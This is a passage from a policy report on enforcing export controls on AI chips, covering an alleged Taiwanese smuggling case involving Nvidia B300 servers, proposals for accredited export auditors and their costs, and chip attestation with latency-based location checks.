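A financial auditor could also have tested the order by asking Flying Tiger how it meant to pay. Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, bought the servers for Flying Tiger and advanced the funds, which kept Supermicro from examining where Flying Tiger's money came from. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* reports that the Nvidia manager allegedly hid that Flying Tiger was short of funds and that a mainland Chinese company was paying. TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to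 China* (2026) puts the price of a B300 server in China at about $1 million, close to double the American price. At roughly $500,000 each, 130 servers would have cost $65 million.

### The visit of 10 September 2025

Any order of eight or more servers requires a site visit by sales and technical staff from both Nvidia and Supermicro. Two days after the declaration, the Nvidia manager and a Supermicro sales manager visited Chief Telecom with colleagues who allegedly knew nothing of the plan. A Chief Telecom project manager had made it look as though Flying Tiger was renting a working machine room there. Flying Tiger produced a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead of a lease.

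The Nvidia manager allegedly knew about the substitution. According to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, he asked Nvidia to approve the sale before the review was finished. Focus Taiwan reports that he claimed the required verification was complete, and Supermicro then agreed to sell all 130 servers.

Accounts differ on what the visitors noticed. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relies on DIGITIMES, reports that inspectors found a working site without the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 servers, and that nobody spoke up. UDN and Focus Taiwan report that the defendants concealed the shortfall. Their version is probably closer to the indictment because it isn't relayed from another publication. TNW also describes the colleagues as "unsuspecting".

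If the shortfall was hidden, even a competent engineer could have walked through the site without noticing it. A visitor can see racks with their lights on, but the amount of power a tenant may draw is written in the contract. The visitors needed that figure and a signed lease, and apparently got neither.

Chief Telecom said in June that its services had never involved anything illegal and that it would punish any employee who had broken the law, according to UDN's *涉嫌出口AI伺服器至中港澳？*.

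### Calculating the power

The usual published figure for Nvidia's own eight-chip B300 server is about 14 kilowatts. Supermicro's version may differ slightly, so a real check should use the data sheet for the exact model. At 14 kilowatts each, the order needs

130 × 14 kW = 1,820 kW, or about 1.8 megawatts.

Cooling and electrical losses might add 40% in a warm climate, which brings the total to

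1,820 kW × 1.4 ≈ 2,550 kW.

A tenant's lease normally states how much power the tenant's equipment may use, so the inspector should compare that limit with the 1,820-kilowatt result. The landlord's contract with the electricity company also has to cover cooling, so the inspector should compare its limit with the 2,550-kilowatt result plus whatever the other tenants need.

A non-specialist could easily confuse the power supplied to the whole building with the power available to the tenant. Ten megawatts sounds ample for 130 servers, but the tenant may have rented one corner of the building with only 50 kilowatts. Another likely mistake is adding up the power ratings on the labels of a server's power supplies. Servers carry spare supplies in case one fails, so the total can be well above what the server ever draws, and an honest buyer might fail the check.

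Chief Telecom's actual figures do not appear to be public, so this example is hypothetical. A lease for 20 racks with 10 kilowatts each would be a respectable amount of space for ordinary servers, but its 200 kilowatts would be enough for only 14 B300 servers, about a ninth of the order.

Small shortfalls are harder to interpret. The rated figure is a maximum, and servers often draw less, so a buyer with 1,500 kilowatts might have a good explanation. An inspector could send that case to an engineer. If the buyer had only 200 kilowatts, the inspector could refuse approval until the buyer showed a contract for the remaining power.

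### Racks, floor space and bandwidth

A lease can provide enough power in total but too little per rack. In the made-up lease, no rack could run even one B300 server, because each rack supplies 10 kilowatts and a server needs 14. The table is based on the assumptions that a rack is tall enough for at most four servers and that each rack needs 2.5 square metres of floor space, including a share of the aisles.

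| Power per rack | Servers per rack | Racks for 130 servers | Floor space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0 | The order does not fit | – |
| 15 kW | 1 | 130 | About 325 m² |
| 30 kW | 2 | 65 | About 160 m² |
| 60 kW | 4 | 33 | About 80 m² |

Floor space is the weakest of these measures, because a well-equipped room of 80 square metres could hold the whole order, while a room four times as large might not have enough power for any of it. Racks are better evidence if the inspector counts them and asks the landlord to confirm in writing how much power is available to each one.

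Checking bandwidth takes more technical judgement. It is unclear from the reports whether Chief Telecom's shortfall was in the connection to the outside world or in the network between servers. A slow outside connection delays work but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Moving 100 terabytes of training data takes about 22 hours at 10 gigabits per second and about nine days at one gigabit per second. A developer training a model for months could accept a nine-day wait, but a cloud company serving many customers probably couldn't. The network between servers matters most if they are to work on one model together. A specialist would have to set a minimum bandwidth for each declared use, which an inspector could then compare with the order for cables and switches.

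For power and racks, a specialist need only supply the server's rated power, its size and an allowance for cooling. A clerk could then compare the order with the site before anyone booked a visit. The clerk should preferably work outside sales, because the two Supermicro managers received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 for completing the orders, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

An auditor also doesn't need to be an engineer to tell a quotation from a lease. A quotation offers space at a price, and the customer may never accept it. To confirm a lease, the auditor would look for both parties' signatures, a start date and proof that the tenant had paid a deposit or rent. The auditor should request these from the landlord's accounts department, not from a contact the buyer suggests, since Chief Telecom's project manager allegedly took part in the deception.

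### What a large enough site leaves open

The calculation can show that a site is too small for an order, but sufficient capacity does not prove that the servers are there. Flying Tiger could have rented 1,820 kilowatts, passed the check and still sent every server to China.

A genuine lease would have been expensive, though perhaps not enough to stop the scheme. At $200 per kilowatt per month, a rough guess based on American prices, one year would have cost about $4.4 million. That is about a fifth of the $21.2 million that prosecutors say the 74 resold servers brought in after the cost of the goods. The lease would also have involved a landlord who expected equipment to arrive and might have asked why the room was empty.

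A buyer can also use the same site to justify orders from several suppliers. If it has a genuine lease for 2,000 kilowatts and orders 130 servers from each of three manufacturers, each manufacturer finds that its order needs 1,820 kilowatts, which fits within the lease, and approves the sale. Together the orders need 5,460 kilowatts. Comparing the three orders would reveal this, but the manufacturers compete and may not want to share them. A government could require them to report large orders by address. A supplier acting alone could ask the landlord how much of the tenant's power is already in use or reserved for other equipment.

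Honest buyers sometimes order servers before their building is ready, so a site without enough power today is not proof of fraud. The inspector could ask for a dated agreement with the electricity company and hold the delivery until the connection is working.

Supermicro delivered two servers, then 64, then another 64. The first two needed only 28 kilowatts, so an inspector who looked at each delivery separately might have approved a very small site. An inspector can avoid this by comparing the site with the whole order before the first delivery. When an order arrives in stages, the inspector can also ask before each later delivery to see the servers that have already arrived.

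| Servers | Alleged route | Export from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Directly to China | 20 January 2026 |
| 26 | Through Indonesia | 30 January |
| 24 | Through Indonesia | February |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | By 11 April |
| 56 | Declared for Japan | Stopped by customs |

All 66 servers in the first two deliveries had left Taiwan by the end of February, and Lianhe Zaobao dates the deliveries to January and March. If the last 64 servers came in March, an inspector who visited Chief Telecom just before that delivery would have found none of the 66. Flying Tiger could have claimed they were in storage, but would then have had to produce them. Cancelling the last delivery would have kept eight more servers from reaching China, and customs would not have had to catch the other 56. It would not have recovered the servers already in China.

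### How customs stopped the last 56

Customs officials noticed something irregular when the exporter declared the remaining servers for a company in Japan, and they demanded a permit for strategic high-tech goods. UDN reports that the man handling the exports applied for one with false documents he had pasted together from pages of Supermicro's website. The case came to light before he received the permit. It is unclear what made this shipment look different from the earlier ones.

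Flying Tiger had told Supermicro that the servers would be installed in Taiwan, so it should have had no reason to send 56 new ones to Japan. A clerk could have seen the contradiction from the destination alone by comparing the end-user statement with the shipping documents. But the statement was made to the supplier, and customs may never have had a copy.

According to UDN, the investigation began when the coast guard came across the server exports while looking into drug smuggling. PBS NewsHour reports that Supermicro attributes the arrests of its two former employees to its cooperation with the authorities. Both accounts can be true if the company began helping after the coast guard's discovery. TNW reports that Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist. This leaves fewer sites to check, although Flying Tiger had also been on the whitelist.

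### Megaspeed and the Singapore inquiries

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company, is harder to judge from outside. US authorities have reportedly examined whether it helped China obtain restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia reportedly visited Megaspeed's data centres in 2025 and said it had found no sign of diversion. That is useful evidence, but Nvidia had an interest in the answer because it had sold the chips. An outside checker would want to compare the number of servers Megaspeed bought with the number at each site and the power it had contracted there.

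Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it had been investigating several companies since February 2025, including Megaspeed and Supermicro, over possible false declarations in server purchases and related offences. Mint reports that the ministry also investigated Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, but found insufficient evidence that she committed the suspected offences. Mint's account of the ministry's statement does not mention any inspection of Megaspeed's data centres.

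The ministry said it had received only limited cooperation from Supermicro and had repeatedly asked the US Department of Justice and the FBI for help in securing more. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer. Investigators could test the claim about Megaspeed against Supermicro's sales records and the serial numbers of Megaspeed's servers.

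An earlier Singapore case resembles the Taiwanese one more closely. In 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, as part of an inquiry into 22 people and companies. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Singapour : trois hommes inculpés dans une affaire de serveurs* reports that two of the men allegedly told Supermicro that the servers would go only to the authorised end user. The servers went to Malaysia, which opened its own investigation into whether the shipments had broken Malaysian law. Singapore confirmed that some of the servers contained Nvidia chips but did not say whether the shipments broke US export controls.

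## Accredited auditors for AI chip exports

In the Taiwanese and Southeast Asian cases, Nvidia and Supermicro sent their own employees to check the buyers, and some of those employees allegedly helped the smugglers. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes giving the job to independent firms. Companies importing AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor to check that the declared user still had the chips and to report any sign of diversion to BIS.

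Applicants for accreditation could include the Big Four accountancy networks, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers, and new firms set up for the purpose. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and let the firms compete for clients. It could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence for importers who hire an auditor. Avellar notes that no such system exists yet.

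In Grunewald's basic method, an auditor visits a randomly chosen data centre, counts the servers, compares the total with the expected number and picks a few at random to inspect more closely.

### BIS's own inspections

Grunewald argues that BIS has too few people to do this itself. It makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year on all kinds of controlled goods, and one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald also cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

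The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports a somewhat higher number of checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, nearly all on goods that had already shipped. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. There are 11 of these officers according to a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, or 12 according to Axios (2025), so each did an average of roughly 140 checks in the year, or about three a week.

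For each check, a specialist at BIS picks a shipment from export records, and an officer visits the buyer and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as the licence allows, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because nobody could find the company. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counts 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus over two years, of which 94 (14%) were rated unverified. Private auditors would need the same third rating, or they might pass buyers they had been unable to check.

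A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports for a check over five years, or about one in 14,600. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often BIS checks AI chips. Grunewald thinks BIS checks them very rarely.

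More worryingly, the inspector general's staff found 99 of the 642 checks still open in BIS's computer system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had not put companies with bad results on BIS's watch list. Managers learned about these problems from the audit, and a supervisor partly blamed the computer system, which cannot send reminders. The Russian audit similarly found that the system lacked supporting records for 111 of the 157 checks under review.

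Private auditors could relieve the shortage of visits, but their reports would still go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that his investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle.

BIS may get more staff. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that BIS has requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year and wants 40 more officers abroad. If each officer did 140 checks a year, they could add 5,600 checks annually. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

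### Seventy inspections a month

Grunewald estimates that auditors would have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months if they carried out about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips and visited larger sites more often. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year.

The six-month figure implies a monthly one. If *p* is the chance that an auditor visits a particular chip's site in a given month, the chance of no visit in six months is (1 − *p*)⁶. Setting this to 5% gives

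*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39.

An auditor would therefore have about a 39% chance of visiting the site each month. Seventy visits a month are 840 a year, so the cost of each is

$2,500,000 ÷ 840 ≈ $3,000.

The cost per chip is $2.50 a year. Grunewald says this is 0.005% of the purchase price, which implies a chip price of $50,000.

Seventy visits can reach 39% of a million chips only if each visit covers an average of about 5,600 chips, or 700 eight-chip servers. That is plausible for large data centres, but the number of visits needed rises quickly if the chips are at smaller sites. The table is based on the same 39% chance and $3,000 cost per visit, with all sites the same size.

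| Chips per site | Sites for a million chips | Visits a month | Cost a year | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | About 180 | 70 | $2.5 million | $2.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 390 | $14 million | $14 |
| 100 | 10,000 | About 3,900 | $140 million | $140 |

Grunewald calls $2.5 million an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods, but the table suggests that this figure could be far too low. Still, even $140 is only 0.3% of the price of a $50,000 chip, so Grunewald is probably right that importers could easily afford the audits.

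The 95% figure is for a chip chosen at random, but smugglers can choose where they buy. Suppose 950,000 chips are in 95 data centres with 10,000 each, and the other 50,000 are in 500 small sites averaging 100 chips. An auditor who made all 70 monthly visits to large sites would almost certainly reach them all within six months. This would cover 95% of the chips without visiting any small sites, and a smuggler who noticed would order 100 chips at a time. BIS could prevent this by requiring every audit plan to include a minimum rate of visits to small sites.

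BIS could also make the visits itself if it had the staff. At 140 checks a year each, six officers could make 840 visits, and the 40 officers BIS has requested could cover more than six million chips if they did nothing else. A better argument for private auditors may be that importers would pay for them and their number could grow with the market without waiting for Congress.

An older proposal, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), would check individual chips instead of sites. BIS would keep a registry of exported chips and draw some from it at random every two weeks. The owners would have to post those chips to a US government office at short notice, where staff would check their identity and look for tampering. CNAS expects this to take less than ten minutes per chip, with a camera and a plug-in scanner. If 10,000 of a million chips were missing, the number of checks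 for a 90% chance of drawing at least one would be

ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 229,

or about 460 a year to have that chance in every six-month period. This is the sampling formula for laboratory tests, solved for the number of chips. CNAS puts the cost at about $11 million a year, mostly for staff in 30 offices who could handle many more chips than that.

Checking chips by post would expose empty replicas, and the staff receiving the chips would need only clerical training. A technician would still have to remove each chip from its server, though CNAS notes that data centres already replace faulty chips far more often than the scheme would require. The scheme's main weakness is that it would probably miss small diversions. If 100 chips were missing, 230 checks would have about a 2% chance of selecting one of them. If all 5,600 at one site were missing, the chance would be about 73%, compared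 with 95% for Grunewald's visits.

### Visits that miss a diversion

Grunewald's estimate holds only if a visit to a site reliably exposes a diversion there. If a visit exposes a diversion with probability *d*, the chance of detecting it within six months is 1 − (1 − 0.39*d*)⁶.

| Chance that a visit exposes the diversion | Chance of detection within six months |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 80% | 90% |
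| 50% | 73% |
| 20% | 39% |

If visits succeeded half the time, auditors could get back to 95% by doubling the number of visits to 140 a month, for about $5 million a year. The extra visits would help with random failures, such as a tired auditor miscounting, but not with a host who can pass the same test every time. Sun allegedly used some of the same replicas for Supermicro's audit and for the BIS visit four months later. If half of all smugglers had replicas good enough to pass, auditors could catch at most the other half, however often they visited.

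An audit's chance of success depends mostly on what the auditor does on site. If a host sold 35 of its 700 servers and replaced them with replicas, counting the servers would not reveal the swap. Opening ten at random would have a 40% chance of exposing a replica, or 64% over two visits in six months. Opening 59 would raise the chance to 95% on a single visit, but would take nearly 15 hours at 15 minutes per server. A budget of $3,000 would cover this at $150 an hour if the auditor lived nearby.

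A data-centre operator may also refuse to shut down 59 servers, since stopping even one can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips. Reading serial numbers over the network would avoid the interruption, but would only be useful if the auditor could trust the reported numbers.

Many diversions would also be over before the first visit. An auditor with a 39% chance of visiting a site each month would reach it within two months only 63% of the time. Flying Tiger allegedly exported its first 66 servers in about six weeks. Audits would be more useful against a customer like Company-1, which kept ordering for two years, because the supplier could stop the next delivery.

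### Video calls, customer screening and company records

Avellar considers on-site inspections too labour-intensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports, whereas Grunewald would make random visits the standard method. An auditor could use cheaper checks to decide which sites to visit. In the table below, the cost of a visit comes from Grunewald's estimate, and the other costs are rough guesses.

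| Method | Cost per check | Skill | Resistance to staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | $3,000 | Careful counting, and training in what an open server looks like | Good if the auditor chooses which servers to open |
| Auditor-directed video | $300 | The same, plus a technician at the site | Weaker, because the host holds the camera |
| Customer screening | $500 | Reading company records, often in another language | Poor against a shell company with a convincing history |
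| Comparison with company records | $1,000 | Accounting | Good if outsiders supply the records |

In an auditor-directed video inspection, a technician at the site carries the camera and the auditor decides where it goes. The auditor could call without warning, ask the technician to start outside the building and keep filming, then choose a rack and have a server opened. To rule out an old recording, the technician could write down a number the auditor had just made up. Avellar warns that a host could use AI to create a false video feed. Using replicas would be simpler, since they would look the same on video as in person, and an auditor on a call cannot lift one to feel its weight.

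At $300 per call, an auditor could inspect all 180 sites in the first row of the earlier table every month for about $650,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the cost of the visits. The auditor could then visit the hosts who refused a call or repeatedly lost the connection at important moments, along with some hosts chosen at random.

Customer screening can stop some orders before the sale but can't show whether the chips have moved since. Checking the declared use against the buyer's line of business is even cheaper. For example, a timber merchant that orders 5,600 accelerators for AI research should have to explain why it needs them.

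Electricity bills may be the most useful company records, because dummy servers use no power. Seven hundred H200 servers, each drawing up to 10.2 kilowatts and running at 70% of that on average, would use

700 × 10.2 kW × 0.7 × 720 hours ≈ 3.6 million kWh

in a 30-day month, before cooling. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be about $360,000. If the electricity company confirmed a bill of $20,000, the servers would be either switched off or somewhere else. A host could run heaters to raise the bill, but would need a connection of several megawatts to do so. The auditor could also check that customers were paying for the computing, though a determined smuggler could set up false customers too.

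### What auditing standards expect of a non-specialist

Financial auditors regularly check goods they would not know how to make. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 501, which applies in much of the world, requires them to attend the physical count of a company's inventory if the inventory is material (large enough to matter to readers of the accounts), unless attending is impracticable. They inspect the goods, observe how the staff count them and do their own test counts. The standard's guidance suggests tracing some items from the list to the shelves, to check that they exist, and some from the shelves to the list, to check that the list is complete.

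The PCAOB's AS 2510, the equivalent standard in the United States, requires auditors to make or observe some physical counts rather than rely on the books alone. If an outside warehouse holds the goods, auditors ordinarily get written confirmation from the warehouse, and do more if the amounts are significant. Similarly, the landlord of a rented data centre could easily confirm the chips held there, but the Chief Telecom case is a reason for auditors to visit even when the landlord has done so.

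Some of the PCAOB's advice applies well to dummy servers. Its fraud standard, AS 2401, suggests that auditors look more closely at the contents of boxes and check whether stacks of goods are hollow. An accountant who followed this advice in Company-1's warehouse would have opened some boxes. The standard adds that a specialist may help judge the quality of goods such as perfumes and chemicals.

When an auditor uses an outside specialist, such as a jeweller to value a company's diamonds, ISA 620 and AS 1210 require the auditor to assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, agree on the work to be done, and evaluate the findings. Under ISA 620, the auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. An auditor who relies on an engineer's certificate therefore has to know enough about the subject to ask sensible questions and notice if the answers conflict with other evidence.

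An accountancy firm could audit AI chips with an engineer's help. The engineer would write the test procedure, train the staff and examine any server that gave a strange result, while the accountant would choose the servers, keep the list and sign the report. One engineer could support many accountants. Nvidia's engineers know its chips best, but Nvidia often supplies the importer being audited, and under AS 1210, auditors should consider a specialist's business ties to the company they are auditing.

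BIS could not rely on companies' existing financial audits alone. The inventory standards cover goods for sale or for use in production, but a data centre's servers are equipment, so its financial auditor may check them from invoices without counting them. Materiality is also a poor threshold for detecting smuggling. A thousand chips at $50,000 each are worth $50 million, which might be immaterial to a very large cloud company but would be a serious diversion. BIS would have to set its own limit on how many missing chips an auditor may overlook.

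### Chips pledged to lenders

Lenders that accept chips as collateral have their own reasons to know where the chips are, and they also have to make sure that nobody else has a claim on them. In 2023 CoreWeave, an American cloud company, announced that it had borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia chips as collateral.

Lenders who take equipment as collateral commonly ask for a list of serial numbers, register their claim publicly and reserve the right to inspect. Some also hire outside examiners and appraisers. There seems to be little public evidence of how thoroughly they check GPUs, or whether anyone opens the servers.

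*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, recommends that lenders add export-control checks to their loan assessments, screen the data centre's customers, and make export-control violations a possible event of default, which can allow a lender to demand early repayment. These measures would give a lender reason to ask for an export auditor's report, though none of them involves counting chips.

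A lender's inspection would be useful evidence for an export auditor, because the lender loses money if chips on the list are missing. It would be less useful for finding chips the borrower never listed. Smugglers who pay cash would avoid this check.

### Who pays the auditor

Under Grunewald's plan, the importer would choose and pay the auditor, and a dishonest importer would look for one who finds nothing. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had less training or when one of its members had audited the factory before.

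Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, find that when financial audits became compulsory, the extra demand came from smaller companies with little reason to want an audit, and was met by smaller audit firms with less experienced staff. They conclude that low-quality audits may limit what such mandates achieve. A shell company used to smuggle chips has even less reason than those companies to want a good audit.

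Even an honest reviewer can miss a scheme by examining too little. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) describes a review that Supermicro's board commissioned in 2024, after its auditor, EY, resigned because it could no longer rely on management. A board committee, with a law firm and forensic accountants, reviewed 11 export transactions and saw no evidence that anyone at the company tried to evade export controls. Prosecutors allege that diversion to China took place in 2024 and 2025. If 5% of the company's transactions had been suspect, a random sample of 11 would have missed them all 57% of the time. It is unclear how the committee chose the transactions it reviewed.

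Grunewald's safeguards are accreditation, approved audit plans and penalties for auditors who don't carry out their plans. The plans would deal with narrow reviews quite well, since BIS could specify how many servers to open and who picks them. The penalties are less convincing because an auditor could complete every step carelessly and still have carried out the plan. BIS would therefore need to require evidence from each visit, such as photographs of the opened servers and their serial numbers.

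At $50,000 each, the 5,600 chips at an average site are worth $280 million, more than a hundred times the annual fees for auditing a million chips, so a firm that did only export audits might earn more from one bribe than from years of honest work. A Big Four firm that took a bribe would risk the rest of its business, which is a reason to prefer one to a start-up. Manufacturers would be an odd choice of auditor because they would be auditing their own customers.

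BIS could go further and stop importers from choosing their auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. BIS could likewise collect the fees, assign auditors at random and repeat 5% of the visits itself, or 42 visits a year for every million chips.

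Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and six to 14 people to run it. At $300,000 per employee, the figure CNAS used for its own proposal, running it would cost $1.8 million to $4.2 million a year. The government could therefore spend as much on supervising the auditors as importers would pay to have a million chips audited.

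### The licensing rule of November 2026

A new BIS rule may make it easier to introduce export audits. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. BIS could make an audit a condition of these licences. Four of the five countries are in the region that has a single officer.

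The rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, under which BIS could approve data centres in advance. Grunewald had cited BIS's wider Validated End-User programme as relevant experience, because it too involves vetting companies, reading their regular reports and arranging site visits.

Auditors might also have to check who uses the chips. The rule requires a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. At 15,840 TPP per H200, that is

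12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips,

or about 95 servers. To find out who was renting them, an accountant could read the customer contracts and match them to invoices and bank receipts, but might need technical help to work out how many chips each customer had used.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a foreign data centre does not provide enough information to verify compliance, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. This gives exporters a reason to want an independent audit of the data centre's customers. But WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate remote access, since the bureau previously advised that providing computing power was outside its rules. If a court ruled that BIS lacks this authority, auditors might lose the work of auditing customers, though they could still count the chips.

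## Chips that report their own identity and location

An auditor who reads serial numbers over a network has to trust the computer that reports them, unless the chips support attestation. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself, and software elsewhere checks the signature. If that software also times the reply, it can calculate the chip's maximum possible distance from the server that sent the request.

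### Model names that software can change

A technician can list a server's GPUs with one command, which prints a name such as "NVIDIA H200" for each. The name passes through several layers of software before it reaches the screen, and the server's owner controls most of them. The simplest forgery is to replace the command with a short script that prints "NVIDIA H200" whatever chips are installed. An inspector who starts the server from their own USB drive avoids that trick, but the firmware (the software stored on the card itself) could still supply a false name.

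Sellers of counterfeit gaming cards load altered firmware onto an old Nvidia chip so that the computer displays the name of a newer one. These fakes were common enough by 2018 that GPU-Z, a free program for identifying graphics cards, added a warning for them. There seems to be no confirmed public case involving a data-centre accelerator. In the Supermicro case, the replicas allegedly did not work at all, so the smugglers had no software to alter.

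Software can also report wrong numbers by accident. Nvidia fixed a bug that showed duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 GPUs, according to the release notes in its *Fleet Intelligence*. An inspector who saw the same number twice could reasonably have suspected forgery.

### How attestation works

Nvidia includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. In general terms, the check has five steps:

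1. During manufacture, Nvidia fixes a secret key inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. The checker sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip measures its firmware and settings, combines the measurements with the random number and signs the result.
4. The checker follows a chain of certificates. The first confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, and each later one confirms the signature on the certificate before it. The chain ends at a root key that the checker already knows to be Nvidia's.
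5. The checker compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. If everything matches, the chip passes.

Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily or on demand. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares the evidence with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

The random number stops an operator from reusing old replies. Without it, the operator could save one genuine reply, sell the chip to China and send the saved reply every day afterwards.

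A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip answered the challenge and was running approved firmware. An inspector needs no technical training to read that result. A fail is harder to interpret, because the check also covers whether the configuration is up to date, and an honest operator may have postponed an update. If the check cannot run, an inspector should record that as a third result, as BIS does with its "unverified" rating.

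A pass does not prove that the chip is inside the server in front of the inspector. A replica with a cheap computer inside could forward the challenge to a genuine chip in another country and return the chip's reply. The inspector could expose this by opening the server or, without a visit, by timing the reply.

### Distance from the reply time

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known address, sends a challenge and gets the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel there and back, so the chip can be at most

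200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

away. It may be much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. The table applies the same calculation to a landmark in Singapore.

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore or nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | A larger part of Southeast Asia, but not mainland China |
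| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Possibly the Chinese island of Hainan, which begins just under 2,000 km away |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | Most of Asia, including nearly all of China |

An operator who adds delay on purpose only makes this circle larger. A chip in Singapore might then appear to be anywhere within 6,000 km. A smuggler who has moved the chip to Shenzhen needs a fast reply to make it look as if the chip never left Singapore. But Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the round trip through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. A relay computer in Singapore doesn't help, because it lacks the secret key and has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen.

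Timing is of little use without attestation, since any computer in Singapore could answer quickly. Ordinary congestion has little effect on the estimate because the landmark can send many challenges and use the fastest reply. If nine replies take 30 milliseconds and one takes eight, the chip is within 800 km of the landmark.

### Maximum distances and estimated positions

Many location services estimate a position instead of calculating a maximum distance. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) notes that internet delays correlate strongly with distance despite detours and congestion, and that some methods are accurate to a few hundred metres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a regulator could locate an AI chip by converting the delay from each of several landmarks into an estimated distance, then combining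 the distances.

Smugglers can manipulate an estimate of a chip's location more easily than a calculation of its maximum distance. Avellar warns that they could lengthen delays by sending traffic along a roundabout route, or shorten them with dark fibre, cable that carries no other traffic. Suppose the software calculates distance using an average speed of 100 km per millisecond for ordinary internet routes. A chip in Shenzhen could reply over a direct private line in 26 milliseconds, or 13 each way, and the software would place it 1,300 km from Singapore, well outside mainland China. The maximum-distance calculation would give 2,600 km and correctly leave Shenzhen as a possibility. An inspector should therefore ask for the maximum distance as well as the estimate.

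The 200 km figure applies to ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, and signals in newer hollow fibres are nearly as fast. A cautious checker would use the higher speed, which places a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 1,500 km. A 1,500 km radius around Singapore would still exclude mainland China.

Location is harder to verify in places near China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within about 1.8 milliseconds to rule out the mainland, or 1.2 at the higher speed. The chip might take longer than that just to sign. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). If that is a strict maximum distance, a reply over fibre would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, so the figure is probably an estimate or assumes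 a landmark very close by.

Avellar suggests placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a registry that ties each chip to an address. She cites costs of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. For a million chips, the annual cost would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip. That is at least as much as Grunewald's on-site audits would cost at large data centres, but checking small sites would add little to the total, because one landmark can check every site within range.

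### What the inspector does with the results

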